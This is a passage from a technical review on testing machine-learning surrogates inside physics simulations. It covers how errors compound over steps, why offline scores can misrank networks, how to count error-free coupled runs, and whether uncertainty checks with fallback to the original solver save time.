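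The random tests and the formal bounds also cover different inputs. Giraud and colleagues drew demands between 60% and 100% of their nominal values and made them rise and fall together, as real demands tend to. The formal bound lets each demand vary independently within that range, including in combinations that would almost never occur. It limits the size of a violation but doesn't account for how often violations occur. If none of the 5,000 random cases breaks a limit, violations occur in less than about 0.06% of cases drawn the same way, but they could be of any size.

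These methods would be difficult to apply to a chemistry surrogate. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis could compare their network with the truth because the truth was a short quadratic formula, whereas a stiff chemistry solver computes its answer through many repeated steps, with no such formula. Giraud and colleagues ran into this problem with a second type of network, which predicts generator settings and leaves an iterative solver to calculate the rest of the grid's state. They could bound the network's outputs, but not the line flows that the solver calculated from them.

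## Testing the surrogate inside the larger simulation

In a coupled run, the damage an error does depends on what happens to it over the following steps.

### How one error spreads

Let $e_n$ be the error in the simulated state after $n$ steps. The next step adds a new error $\epsilon_n$, which the surrogate would make even from the correct state, and carries over the old error multiplied by a factor $J$:

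$$e_{n+1} = \epsilon_n + J\,e_n.$$

The surrogate's local sensitivity, $J$, is the change in its output per unit change in its input. Suppose the surrogate makes one error of 1 dex and no others. If $J$ is 0.9, the error shrinks to 0.35 dex after ten steps and 0.005 dex after 50. If $J$ is 1, the error stays at 1 dex. If $J$ is 1.1, even an error of 0.01 dex, too small to be catastrophic under any sensible tolerance, grows to 1.2 dex in 50 steps.

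New errors also add up. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.001 dex and $J$ is 1. If all the errors have the same sign, they total 10 dex after 10,000 steps. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.1 dex. With $J$ at 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.01 dex, because old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive.

A real state has many variables, so $J$ becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, which holds the sensitivity of every output to every input. An eigenvalue of this matrix is the factor by which it stretches an error in a particular direction. In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) judge stability by the size of the largest eigenvalue. If it is above 1, some errors grow at every step. If all the eigenvalues are below 1 in size, errors eventually die out, although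 some can grow at first.

Researchers trained 29 networks on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test problem with chaotic waves. Networks that predicted the next state directly tended to have Jacobians with eigenvalues well above 1, and their errors grew quickly. Other networks predicted the rate of change, which a numerical integrator then used to compute the next state. The Jacobian of this combined step is the identity matrix plus a term proportional to the time step, so its eigenvalues stay close to 1 when the steps are short. Old errors then persist at about the same size, and the total error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

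The networks were stable partly because they failed to learn the fine detail. For the finest ripples on the grid, the term added to the identity matrix would be about 1,000 in the true equation, but it was only about 0.001 in the trained networks.

The formula is accurate only for small errors. A catastrophic error can push the state into conditions where $J$ is quite different. The host simulation also has its own sensitivity, which can be much larger than the surrogate's.

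### When the error exceeds the real change

The new errors a surrogate adds at each step do the most harm when the host simulation takes very short time steps. In a gas-dynamics code, the smallest cells can force the whole simulation to take steps far shorter than the time in which the chemistry changes. The surrogate's error per step stays about the same, but there are many more steps.

Ono and Sugimura tested this on gas that should have stayed at almost exactly 300 kelvin. Over 1,000 short updates with their surrogate, the temperature fell and then drifted up to 600 kelvin. In much denser gas, the surrogate correctly raised the temperature to about 2,000 kelvin in the first step, but then missed the slow cooling that should have followed, because the cooling in each step was smaller than the prediction error. When the surrogate covered the same period in one long step, it reproduced the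 evolution almost perfectly. Forcing the short updates to conserve hydrogen and electric charge did not help.

Their remedy, which scales down the change predicted over a longer interval, uses this rule for a quantity $x$ and a time step $\Delta t$:

$$\Delta x = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,\Delta x_{\text{pred}}(\tau) & \text{if } \Delta t < \tau,\\[2mm] \Delta x_{\text{pred}}(\Delta t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

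Here $\tau$ is the time in which $x$ changes by 10%, a change larger than the surrogate's typical error. A second network estimates $\tau$ and adds about 50% to the computing time. Halving the time step now halves the error per step, so taking more steps no longer increases the total error.

The test applied the ordinary and rescaled updates to a collapsing cloud, simplified to a single cell. The ordinary updates went clearly wrong once the time step was down to a hundredth of the free-fall time (the time the cloud would take to collapse under its own gravity). The rescaled updates stayed close to the reference solver down to a ten-thousandth. No gas flowed between cells, so this was not yet a coupled run.

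Thümmler and Kuroda tried the same rescaling in a coupled run, with their surrogate for the exchange of energy between neutrinos and matter in a collapsing star. It reduced the systematic error, relative to the real change per step, by a factor of 20 for the electron fraction (the number of electrons per proton or neutron) and 49 for the change in entropy. But the simulation still crashed after 59 steps, compared with 50 without the rescaling. Another output, the neutrino radiation, caused the crash. When they held the radiation fixed, the run lasted 2,582 steps without the rescaling and reached its planned end, at almost 10,000 steps, with it. Even then, the density at the star's centre settled at the wrong value.

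An earlier version of their surrogate failed even faster, crashing the simulation within two steps despite an R² of 0.98 for the electron fraction on held-out data. The network also predicted the change in the energy of the matter, which was exactly zero in 59% of updates and tiny in the rest. Its typical error in this prediction was about 5,500 times the typical change. The host code calculates the density partly from this energy, and a 5% error in the energy made the density fall by a factor of about 100 in one or two steps. They solved this by having the network predict entropy instead and calculating the energy with the code's own equations. The simulation then lasted 102 steps.

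An offline test can catch this kind of failure if it uses the host's time step and compares each error with the real change over that step. A temperature error of 1% is within a tolerance of 10%, but it is 100 times the real change if the temperature changes by only 0.01% per step.

### How a run leaves the training data

Thümmler and Kuroda's simulation still crashed with the energy problem solved, because the electron fraction slowly drifted away from its true value. The drift took the gas into states that the real collapse never reaches. By one measure, these states were 73 times as far from the real data as real states are from each other. Entropy reached 62, against a maximum of 7.8 in the real data. The surrogate had learned nothing about such states, so its errors grew and pushed the simulation even further from the real data.

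More training data of the same kind did not help. The simulation still crashed after about 100 steps with a network trained on 2.3 million records from every part of the star, because runs with the reference solver don't contain the states that the surrogate's own errors produce.

Thümmler and Kuroda therefore recorded the states that the coupled run visited, calculated the correct answers with the reference solver, and added both to the training data. Repeating this naively gave runs of 150, 116, 286 and 163 steps. A version that kept the best network and favoured recent states reached 557 steps. They then penalised large values of $J$ during training, and five networks trained this way lasted a median of 1,086 steps. All of these runs covered the early infall. Collecting states in the same way for the period after the core rebounds shortened the average run from 64 steps to 6.

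The rollouts by Janssen and colleagues suggest a similar process in chemistry surrogates. The mean error jumped at the start of each new segment, when the network received its own prediction as a starting state. They suspect these states lie outside the training data.

### Whether offline scores rank surrogates correctly

A researcher usually picks the surrogate with the best offline score and hopes it will also do best in the simulation. Thümmler and Kuroda tested whether it does, using 14 networks. Some were "narrow", trained only on the two densest cells at the centre of the star, and the others were "broad", trained on cells across the star's whole radius. The table describes the main group of each kind, which consists of five networks that differ only in their random seed.

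| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Error in electron fraction after one step | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| Steps survived, by seed | 70, 73, 75, 89, 102 | 13, 21, 21, 26, 29 |
| Where the crash began | Outer region | Dense core |

Networks with larger offline errors tended to last longer. Across all 14 networks, the rank correlation between offline error and survival was +0.73, on a scale from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to +1 (the two rankings agree completely).

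The correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between the two families, because the narrow networks had both larger errors and longer runs. After controlling for family, the correlation fell to −0.04. Within the families it was +0.60 for the narrow networks and −0.31 for the broad ones, neither statistically significant. Offline error was therefore not useful for ranking these networks. With only 14 networks, however, a rough 95% interval around −0.04 runs from about −0.6 to +0.5, so a moderately useful relationship is still possible.

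Small differences in a network or the code that runs it can greatly change how long a coupled run lasts. Runs with two versions of one network, whose offline errors differed by 3%, lasted 56 and 397 steps. In another case, Thümmler and Kuroda ran identical weights through two pieces of code whose outputs agreed to about 15 decimal places. One simulation passed 2,000 steps and the other crashed at step 293, every time they repeated it.

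*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, in steps of a fiftieth of a second. Engineers use the network to train walking controllers without a physics simulator. Singh compared the errors of 97 versions after one step and after a rollout of 100 steps. Among the 57 versions he trained separately, the rank correlation between the two errors was −0.50, so versions with lower error after one step tended to have higher error after 100. Among the other 40, which were compressed copies with rounded or deleted weights, the correlation was +0.89. Over all 97 versions, error after eight steps predicted error after 100 much better than error after one step did, with a correlation of +0.84 against +0.32.

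The reversal among the trained networks comes from differences in their training. Some were trained to predict only one step from a true state, while others were trained to predict several steps from their own predictions. Singh measured how fast a tiny error grows in each kind, which is the effect of $J$ over many steps. The last column converts his rates into the factor by which an error changes in two seconds.

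| Steps predicted in training | Growth rate per second | Factor after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.61 | 3.4 |
| 2 | +0.44 | 2.4 |
| 8 | −0.43 | 0.42 |
| 16 | −1.13 | 0.10 |
| 32 | −1.38 | 0.06 |

Networks trained on one step had a 14% lower error after one step than those trained on eight, but 2.6 times the error after 100. A one-step test cannot detect this because it never feeds the network's errors back into it. The −0.50 is exploratory and comes from only four independent test trajectories, so its exact size means little. Singh's evidence that training on rollouts improves long predictions is firmer, because the improvement held in all ten recorded episodes when he left each out of training in turn.

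Accurate rollouts did not guarantee that a surrogate was useful for training controllers. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published network on data from another physics model and trained controllers inside each. All 18 had lower errors than the original after one step and after eight, but 13 produced controllers that mostly failed to walk. In a secondary analysis, a better check was to run an existing controller inside each copy and measure how well it followed its commands.

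Janssen and colleagues' chemistry surrogates kept the same ranking more often. The table gives their mean errors in dex for direct predictions and for rollouts that restart from the network's own output after every ten time points.

| Network | Primordial | Primordial parametric | Cloud | Cloud parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullyConnected | 0.094 → 0.273 | 0.259 → 0.719 | 0.035 → 0.246 | 0.244 → 0.441 |
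| MultiONet | 0.343 → 0.499 | 0.613 → 0.667 | 0.034 → 0.187 | 0.121 → 0.938 |
| LatentNeuralODE | 0.661 → 1.26 | 0.693 → 1.58 | 1.92 → 1.92 | 1.51 → 1.85 |
| LatentPoly | 0.843 → 1.24 | 0.743 → 1.60 | 1.64 → 1.78 | 1.37 → 2.04 |

Janssen and colleagues conclude that FullyConnected and MultiONet lose accuracy faster under repeated use than the two latent networks. The difference is clearest on the plain cloud data, where the errors of FullyConnected and MultiONet rose five- to sevenfold while those of the latent networks barely changed. But the latent networks were already wrong there by a typical factor of 40 or more, so they had little accuracy left to lose. On both primordial datasets, the latent networks' errors rose by more dex than those of FullyConnected and MultiONet, which also kept the lower mean error on all four datasets. But on the parametric cloud data, MultiONet started as the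 most accurate of the four networks and had the largest error by the end of the rollout.

The largest of these comparisons comes from climate modelling. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a network to replace the detailed calculation of clouds, turbulence and radiation in each column of a simplified climate model of an ocean-covered planet. They tested 330 networks in each of nine configurations, 2,970 in total, and ran every network in the climate model for a simulated year. The offline score is the RMSE of the predicted heating, and the coupled score is the median temperature error of the runs that finished.

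| Configuration | Offline error (K/day) | Runs that finished | Coupled error (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 42.7% | 3.48 |
| Trained on absolute instead of squared error | 1.91 | 75.1% | 4.64 |
| No dropout | 1.85 | 28.5% | 2.51 |
| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70.0% | 3.24 |
| No information from the previous step | 2.50 | 10.0% | 4.28 |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing it lowered the offline error and made completed climate model runs more accurate, but more runs crashed. Training on absolute error also lowered the offline error slightly, but it made completed runs less accurate and reduced crashes. Training on three climates made completed runs more accurate and reduced crashes, with no detectable change in offline error.

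Offline error was still informative within most configurations. Among the standard networks that finished the year, its rank correlation with the coupled temperature error was 0.86. The stellar-collapse result may differ partly because of sample size and partly because Lin and colleagues correlated offline error with accuracy in surviving runs, not with survival. They estimate that about 384 networks are needed to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 kelvin between two configurations, but only 29 to detect the difference of almost 1 kelvin that came from removing dropout.

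### Runs that finish with a wrong answer

A simulation can run without crashing and still be badly wrong. In one of Thümmler and Kuroda's tests, a safety check sent 99.88% of the cells back to the reference solver and left the network only 0.12%. This made the simulation slightly slower than using no surrogate. It ran for 6,000 steps without crashing, but its central density ended 19.9% below that of a run with the reference solver alone.

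The density error stayed below 0.2% for about the first 600 steps, then grew steadily by about 0.004 percentage points per step. Small errors in a constant direction produce this pattern when $J$ is close to 1. A short test would have missed this growth, and so would a count of large errors in single predictions. With a tolerance of 10% on the central density, the run would have failed at around step 3,300.

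An even worse case occurred after the core had rebounded. The network updated the electron fraction and entropy at every step, while the reference solver calculated the radiation every step or every fifth, tenth or twentieth step, depending on the run. The run that used the solver at every step crashed. The other three reached the planned end, but with central densities 100 million to a billion times too low. Counting only crashes would have ranked these three runs above the one that crashed.

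Climate surrogates have since become stable in more realistic models. Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, trained a network on ClimSim, a public dataset for this purpose, and ran it for five simulated years in a model with real continents and seasons. The model called the network about 50 million times, once per column for 384 columns at 72 steps a day. They built in physical rules, for example that cloud water is all ice below about −20 °C and all liquid above freezing. Temperatures in the lower atmosphere, averaged over the five years and around each circle of latitude, were within 2 kelvin of the reference, but some regions had persistent biases. A stable run of this kind shows that the surrogate can work, but it does not establish how often the surrogate fails.

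### Computing an error-free frequency for coupled runs

For coupled runs, one case is a whole simulation. If $T_m$ is the time of the first failure in run $m$, the error-free frequency of $M$ runs up to time $T$ is

$$F_{\text{run}}(T) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{T_m > T\}.$$

The researcher has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Four criteria cover most cases:

- **Crash:** the host's own checks stop the run, or one of its solvers cannot find a solution.
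- **Non-finite values:** a variable becomes infinite or undefined. Some programs carry on after this happens.
- **Physical limits:** the state becomes impossible, for example with a negative abundance, or leaves a range that the researcher has set.
- **Departure from the reference:** a chosen quantity, such as the central density, differs from its value in a run with the reference solver by more than a stated tolerance.

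Suppose a researcher runs 40 simulations of 10,000 steps each and classifies each failed run by the first criterion in the list that it meets.

| Criteria applied | Runs that fail | Error-free frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 4 | 90.0% |
| Crash or non-finite values | 5 | 87.5% |
| The above, or physical limits | 8 | 80.0% |
| The above, or more than 10% from the reference | 14 | 65.0% |

All four figures describe the same runs, so a reported frequency is hard to interpret without its criteria. The Wilson interval for the last figure is also wide, from 50% to 78%, because there were only 40 runs.

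The last criterion requires a second run with the reference solver from each starting state. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers may have to use smaller or shorter simulations than they want, but it also provides a useful control. Thümmler and Kuroda ran their unmodified code through the period after the rebound in which the surrogate kept crashing. The run finished normally, with the central density steady to within 0.1% over the last 3,000 steps, so the host code did not cause the crashes.

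In a chaotic system such as a weather model, two runs of the reference solver drift apart even if their starting states differ only by rounding, so even a perfect surrogate would eventually fail a comparison of daily temperatures. The researcher can instead compare long-term averages and set the tolerance above the difference between two reference runs.

Host programs that clip impossible values can hide failures. When Thümmler and Kuroda clipped the electron fraction or the entropy to its permitted range, the run still crashed after about 550 steps, but a different check stopped it. Recording when a variable first leaves its range is therefore useful, even if the host corrects the value.

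The frequency depends heavily on run length. For the five narrow networks, counting only crashes, it is 100% at 50 steps, 40% at 80 and zero at 110. The collapse takes 53,203 steps to reach the rebound. Extrapolating from short runs is risky because a drift can stay below the tolerance for a long time and then cause every run to fail. Plotting $F_{\text{run}}(T)$ against $T$ shows whether failures are still increasing at the end of the test.

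Repeating a run adds information only if something changes between runs. Thümmler and Kuroda's host code has no randomness, and five repeats with the same network gave exactly the same number of steps. Evaluating one trained network requires many starting states, and evaluating a training method also requires many training seeds. Running ten networks from the same ten starting states produces 100 simulations, but these are not 100 independent cases, because a bad network may fail from every state.

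A single run can be very misleading. One training method produced a network that lasted 2,625 steps, but five later networks trained with the same method lasted a median of 1,086 steps, and the best of them lasted 1,862.

Five runs are also too few to estimate a failure rate. If all five succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 45%. It takes 29 independent runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. Lin and colleagues' 330 runs per configuration put the survival rate of the standard networks between 37% and 48%.

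### Whether a tail rate predicts coupled failure better than a mean

If the offline catastrophic-error rate could predict which surrogates fail in a coupled run, it would save a lot of computing. None of these experiments shows whether it predicts failure better than the mean error does. Thümmler and Kuroda compared survival with average errors, and Lin and colleagues used the RMSE, but neither group tested the share of errors above a fixed tolerance as a predictor.

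The case for the tail rate is strong if one bad value can stop the host and the test inputs resemble those in the simulation. The expected number of bad values is then the rate times the number of calls, whereas the mean error only sets an upper limit on that number. But many of the failures above began with small errors that mattered because they all had the same sign or because the host was extremely sensitive to one variable. A tail rate with an ordinary tolerance would miss these errors. The mean absolute error would not reliably catch them either, because it ignores their direction. The average signed error, which is close to zero when overestimates and underestimates cancel, would be a better warning of drift.

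Janssen and colleagues' results allow a small comparison of this kind. Ranking the networks by the mean error of their direct predictions puts four of the 24 pairs of networks in the wrong order by rollout score, while ranking by the 99th percentile misorders seven. This slightly favours the mean, but the test is biased towards it because the rollout score is itself a mean. A percentile also differs from a failure rate at a fixed tolerance, and these rollouts had no host simulation that could crash.

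In Lin and colleagues' climate experiment, networks trained on squared error crashed more often than those trained on absolute error, even though squared error penalises large errors more heavily. This is another reason for caution, but the evidence is only indirect, since the change in training may have affected much more than the tail of the error distribution.

An experiment on the scale of Lin and colleagues' could settle which offline score best predicts failure in one host simulation. It would need a few hundred networks of the same design, to avoid the false correlation that differences between families created among the 14 stellar-collapse networks. The researchers would use inputs from the real simulation to measure each network's mean error, average signed error and catastrophic-error rate at a tolerance fixed in advance. They would then run all the networks in the host and compare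 how well each score predicts the failures under each criterion. The best predictor may well differ between a host that crashes on one bad value and one that slowly drifts.

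## Catching bad predictions and falling back on the original solver

A host simulation can score each of the surrogate's predictions for how doubtful it looks, accept those that score below a threshold, and send the rest to the reference solver. A lower threshold catches more bad predictions but also sends more good ones to the solver, which reduces the time the surrogate saves.

### Compound parameterization

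Climate modellers had such a system by 2008. Krasnopolsky and colleagues called theirs a compound parameterization, "parameterization" being the modellers' term for a scheme that calculates a process such as radiation. It combines the original scheme, the surrogate, and another network that predicts the size of the surrogate's error from the same inputs. At each call, the host model uses the surrogate's output if the predicted error is below a threshold, and otherwise runs the original scheme.

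In a test on solar heating, the predicted errors were close to the actual ones. Krasnopolsky reports that the check rejected less than 1% of the surrogate's outputs. Rejecting them greatly reduced the random error, and the extreme errors most of all. The ocean wave model, which was much less tolerant of errors, used a different check, an inverse network that works back from the surrogate's output to the input that should have produced it. If that input differs from the real one, the output is suspect.

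Krasnopolsky also describes using the rejected cases to retrain the surrogate. Each time the original scheme takes over, the host model saves the input and the scheme's output. Once enough of these pairs have accumulated, a short retraining exposes the surrogate to conditions its original training data lacked. This should help when the climate or another part of the model changes and the inputs drift away from that data.

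### Signals of a bad prediction

The doubt score has to be computed without the solver's answer, which is not available when the host has to decide whether to accept a prediction. With every known signal, a badly wrong prediction can still get a low doubt score.

A predicted error, as in the compound parameterization, is the most direct signal of a bad prediction. A single network can also predict both the answer and its likely error. Howard, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model Using Machine Learning*, built such a surrogate for a program that calculates what a weather satellite should observe. The surrogate takes 1,166 inputs and predicts the brightness in ten infrared channels, with an expected error for each. They suggest running the original program instead, or discarding the observation, wherever the expected error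 is too large.

The network's expected errors were accurate when they were small but systematically too low when they were large. The underestimation became clear at expected errors about ten times the typical error, the range that matters most for catching catastrophic errors. Larger expected errors still went with larger actual errors, so a threshold could work if the researcher sets it by checking how many real failures it catches instead of assuming the expected error is accurate.

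An error predictor needs examples of failures to learn from. If a surrogate fails once in 10,000 cases, a training set of 10,000 cases contains about one failure. The predictor may also be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions as the surrogate, because both learned from similar data.

Measuring disagreement among several networks requires no examples of failure. The researcher trains the same design several times from different random seeds, then uses the average of the predictions as the answer and their standard deviation as the doubt score. The networks tend to disagree where the training data don't determine the answer. But networks with the same design and data can also make the same mistake. In an extreme case, on Janssen and colleagues' plain molecular-cloud data, five LatentNeuralODE networks disagreed by an average of only 0.008 dex, or about 2%, while their average prediction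 was wrong by 1.91 dex, a factor of about 80.

Distance from the training data is a signal that can work with a single network. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(\mathbf{z}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\,(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})},$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the state to check, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average training state and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each variable and the correlations between variables. With one variable, $D$ is simply the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also picks out unusual combinations, such as a high temperature with a pressure that normally goes with a low one.

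This distance cannot detect a mistake in familiar conditions. It also assumes that the training data form a single oval cloud, so a state in a gap near the middle of the data gets a small distance. In the stellar-collapse simulation, Thümmler and Kuroda measured how well the distance separated bad predictions from good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.996 for large errors but only 0.66 when they also counted the small errors that cause drift.

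Jeong and colleagues also measured unfamiliarity by counting how often a predicted accident left the range covering the middle 98% of the training data. The count was useless as a warning because runs with more out-of-range values had slightly smaller errors (rank correlation −0.15).

The easiest check to compute is often whether a prediction is physically possible. A negative abundance is certainly wrong, and so is a chemical reaction that changes the total amount of carbon. But a prediction can pass these checks and still be wrong. For example, a surrogate can put carbon in the wrong molecule without changing the total. And if the code rescales every output to conserve carbon, the prediction will always pass the carbon check, no matter how bad it is.

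If there is no suitable physical law, the researcher can add an artificial one. *Soft Checksums to Flag Untrustworthy Machine Learning Surrogate Predictions* (Lauer, Blake and Freund, 2024) does this for a surrogate that predicts how much radiation hot matter absorbs at each of 85 frequencies. The surrogate has an extra output trained to equal a simple function of the other 85, such as their sum. The user calculates that function from the 85 predictions and compares the result with the extra output. A large mismatch suggests that the network is working outside the conditions it was trained on.

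Lauer and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of predictions on familiar data passed. Depending on the function and the training method, the check missed between 1.64% and 13.64% of cases from conditions left out of training. The best version's training included random inputs well outside the usual training range and rewarded a mismatch on them. These results may be optimistic, because they tuned the method on the same unfamiliar data they used to test it. They also warn that a network may learn to satisfy the check even when its predictions are wrong, and suggest using several checks at once.

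### How many catastrophic errors an ensemble catches

Janssen and colleagues tested whether disagreement among the five networks in an ensemble could identify doubtful predictions for all their chemistry surrogates. They ranked the test predictions from most to least disagreement and counted how many catastrophic errors appeared near the top. When the tolerance was the 99th percentile of a surrogate's own errors, 1% of its predictions counted as catastrophic.

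For FullyConnected and MultiONet, flagging fewer than 20% of the predictions caught more than 80% of the catastrophic errors on all four datasets. For the latent-evolution models, LatentNeuralODE and LatentPoly, catching 80% required flagging a much larger share. The table, which covers the plain molecular-cloud data, shows part of the reason. Its last column gives the correlation between disagreement and actual error across the test predictions.

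| Network | Mean error of the ensemble | Mean disagreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullyConnected | 0.054 dex | 0.111 dex | 0.80 |
| MultiONet | 0.024 dex | 0.031 dex | 0.65 |
| LatentNeuralODE | 1.91 dex | 0.008 dex | 0.12 |
| LatentPoly | 1.62 dex | 0.306 dex | 0.02 |

Across all four datasets, the correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error was between 0.51 and 0.82 for FullyConnected and MultiONet, and between −0.02 and 0.43 for the latent models. Janssen and colleagues suggest that the latent models' stronger built-in assumptions push all five networks towards the same answer. Even when average disagreement is close to average error, it may not show which predictions are bad. On the parametric primordial data, the LatentNeuralODE networks disagreed by 0.821 dex on average and were wrong by 0.783 dex, but the correlation was only 0.28 because the disagreement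 was often large for predictions with relatively small errors.

To see what this detection rate is worth, let $p$ be the failure rate before fallback, $c$ the share of failures that the check catches, and $d$ the share of all predictions that it defers to the solver. The failure rate among the accepted predictions is

$$p_{\text{acc}} = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1-d}.$$

With $p = 1\%$, $c = 80\%$ and $d = 20\%$, this gives 0.25%. In a simulation with a million cells, the surrogate would make 10,000 catastrophic errors per step. The check would send 200,000 cells to the solver, including 8,000 with catastrophic errors. The other 2,000 errors would be among the 800,000 accepted predictions.

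A fourfold reduction is useful, but 2,000 failures per step could still ruin a sensitive simulation. Also, 96% of the cells that the check sends to the solver did not need to go there. If the solver still handles a fifth of the cells, and these take as long to solve as the others, the chemistry can run at most five times faster than before, however fast the surrogate is.

The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. Janssen and colleagues expect the networks to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs but have not tested this, and they note that an ensemble could agree on a wrong answer for such inputs. They also have not yet tried the fallback in a host simulation.

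### Accepting or rejecting whole accident runs

Jeong and colleagues applied the same idea to entire runs of their nuclear-accident surrogate. The surrogate first predicts the full 72 hours. The run's score is the average Mahalanobis distance between its predicted states and the training data. The analyst accepts the run if the score is below a threshold and otherwise repeats it with MAAP, the original program.

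They split the 1,100 test scenarios in half. They calculated the scores on one half and set the threshold at the 40th percentile, so that 40% of those runs would pass. They then applied the threshold to the other 550 scenarios and repeated the procedure for each of their four networks. The engineering violations in the table are runs that break their criterion for the core-exit temperature.

| Training seed | Runs accepted (of 550) | Accepted runs with R² below zero | 95% upper bound | Engineering violations among accepted runs |
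|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 202 | 0 | 1.47% | 26 (12.9%) |
| 42 | 199 | 0 | 1.49% | 11 (5.5%) |
| 1 | 205 | 0 | 1.45% | 8 (3.9%) |
| 2 | 203 | 0 | 1.46% | 26 (12.8%) |

Across the four networks, the rule accepted an average of 36.8% of runs, and none of the accepted runs had an R² below zero. The network with seed 0 had 18 such failures among the 550 scenarios, and the rule sent all 18 to MAAP. Accepting 202 runs at random would have had less than a 1 in 4,000 chance of avoiding all 18 failures, so the large share of runs sent to MAAP does not by itself explain the result.

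Each upper bound applies to one network, and pooling the four would overstate the evidence because all four were tested on the same 550 scenarios. Even the individual bounds are somewhat optimistic, because Jeong and colleagues chose the 40% level after comparing several rules on those scenarios. Two looser thresholds accepted between five and eight failures per network. A more formal statistical rule accepted between 37.8% and 90.0% of runs, depending on the seed. The 40% rule was the only one that had a stable threshold and accepted no failures for any network. The researchers recommend freezing the whole procedure and testing it again on new MAAP runs.

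The engineering violations are a bigger concern. On average, 8.8% of the accepted runs broke the temperature criterion. With seed 0, the rule sent 91 of the 117 violations (78%) to MAAP, but it also sent 63% of all runs there. The score detected violations only slightly better than chance, at 0.58 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. However, no accepted run had the most serious kind of mistake, in which MAAP's temperature reaches 1,477 kelvin but the surrogate's does not.

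The score probably misses these violations because it measures how unusual the whole run looks. A predicted accident can resemble the training data for 72 hours and still have a peak temperature that is wrong by more than 100 kelvin. Averaging over the run also hides short excursions. A check to catch these violations would have to focus on the core-exit temperature.

The 40% level also means that the share of runs sent to MAAP hardly depends on how good the surrogate is. The threshold depends only on the ranking of the scores, so the rule would send about 60% of runs to MAAP even if the surrogate never failed.

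### When fallback stops saving time

Each deferred case takes at least as long as it would without a surrogate, so there is a point at which fallback no longer saves time. Thümmler and Kuroda derive it for a check that looks only at the input. Let one solver call take 1 unit of time, one surrogate call $r$ units and one check $g$ units. The host checks every case, then runs the solver for a share $d$ of them and the surrogate for the rest. The average time per case is

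$$T = g + d + (1-d)\,r.$$

Fallback saves time if $T$ is below 1, which means

$$d < \frac{1-g-r}{1-r}.$$

Some checks, including ensemble disagreement and most physical checks, need the surrogate's output. The host then has to run the surrogate for every case, so $T = g + r + d$ and the limit drops to $d < 1-g-r$.

Suppose each of five chemistry networks takes 1% of the solver's time, and comparing their outputs takes almost none. Running all five takes 5%, so fallback saves time as long as fewer than 95% of cells go to the solver. If 20% do, the chemistry takes 25% of its original time.

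The time saved in the whole simulation depends on $f$, the share of the running time that the solver took originally:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1 - f\,(1-T)}.$$

The example above makes the simulation about three times faster if chemistry took 90% of the time, but only about 8% faster if it took 10%. The break-even share of deferred cases is the same either way, because $f$ affects how much time the fallback saves or wastes, but not whether it saves or wastes time.

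The formula uses averages. On a parallel computer, all processors wait for the slowest one, so the time saved depends on the deferral share on that processor. If most of the doubtful cells are on one processor, the simulation may save much less time than the formula predicts.

### A check that sent almost everything back

Thümmler and Kuroda measured all these quantities in their stellar-collapse simulation. Their surrogate took 17% of the solver's time per cell. As a check, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which involves multiplying large matrices for every cell. They timed three versions of it.

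| Version of the check | Time relative to the solver | Break-even share of deferred cells |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 39.1% | 53% |
| With better compiler settings | 15.3% | 82% |
| Ignoring correlations between variables | 1.6% | 98% |

In the simulation, the deployed check typically sent 96.8% of cells to the solver, far above the break-even share of 53%, so the routine took 36% longer than it originally did. The routine accounted for only 12% to 17% of the running time on the slowest processor, so the whole simulation became about 4% to 6% slower. A check that took no time would have made the simulation only 0.2% to 0.3% faster.

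The check's running time is easy to underestimate. When Thümmler and Kuroda first timed the check in a separate test program, it took only 3.1% of the solver's time, less than a tenth of the share it took inside the simulation. Most of the difference came from compiler settings.

With better surrogates and better checks, most cells still went back to the original solver. Without fallback, the better of two networks lasted a median of 326 steps and the worse one 82. With fallback, the check sent back 98.1% of cells for the better network and 99.7% for the worse one. Using ensemble disagreement instead of distance as the check kept the simulation stable for longer (1,365 steps against 1,038), but it still sent back 94% of cells. It also requires running several networks for every cell. Each network takes 17% of the solver's compute time, so even with only two, the method would save time only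 if fewer than 66% of cells were sent back.

Nearly all the cells went back to the solver because they were in states unlike the surrogate's training data. Once the surrogate's errors have pushed the simulation that far, a working check has to reject almost every prediction. The solver cannot undo those errors, because it gives the right answer for the state it receives, even if that state is already wrong. Thümmler and Kuroda also ran the solver once every 50 steps, but the simulation still crashed after about 557 steps, just as it did without these corrections. A run with fallback can also drift slowly without ever crashing, as theirs did when the solver handled 99.88% of the cells.

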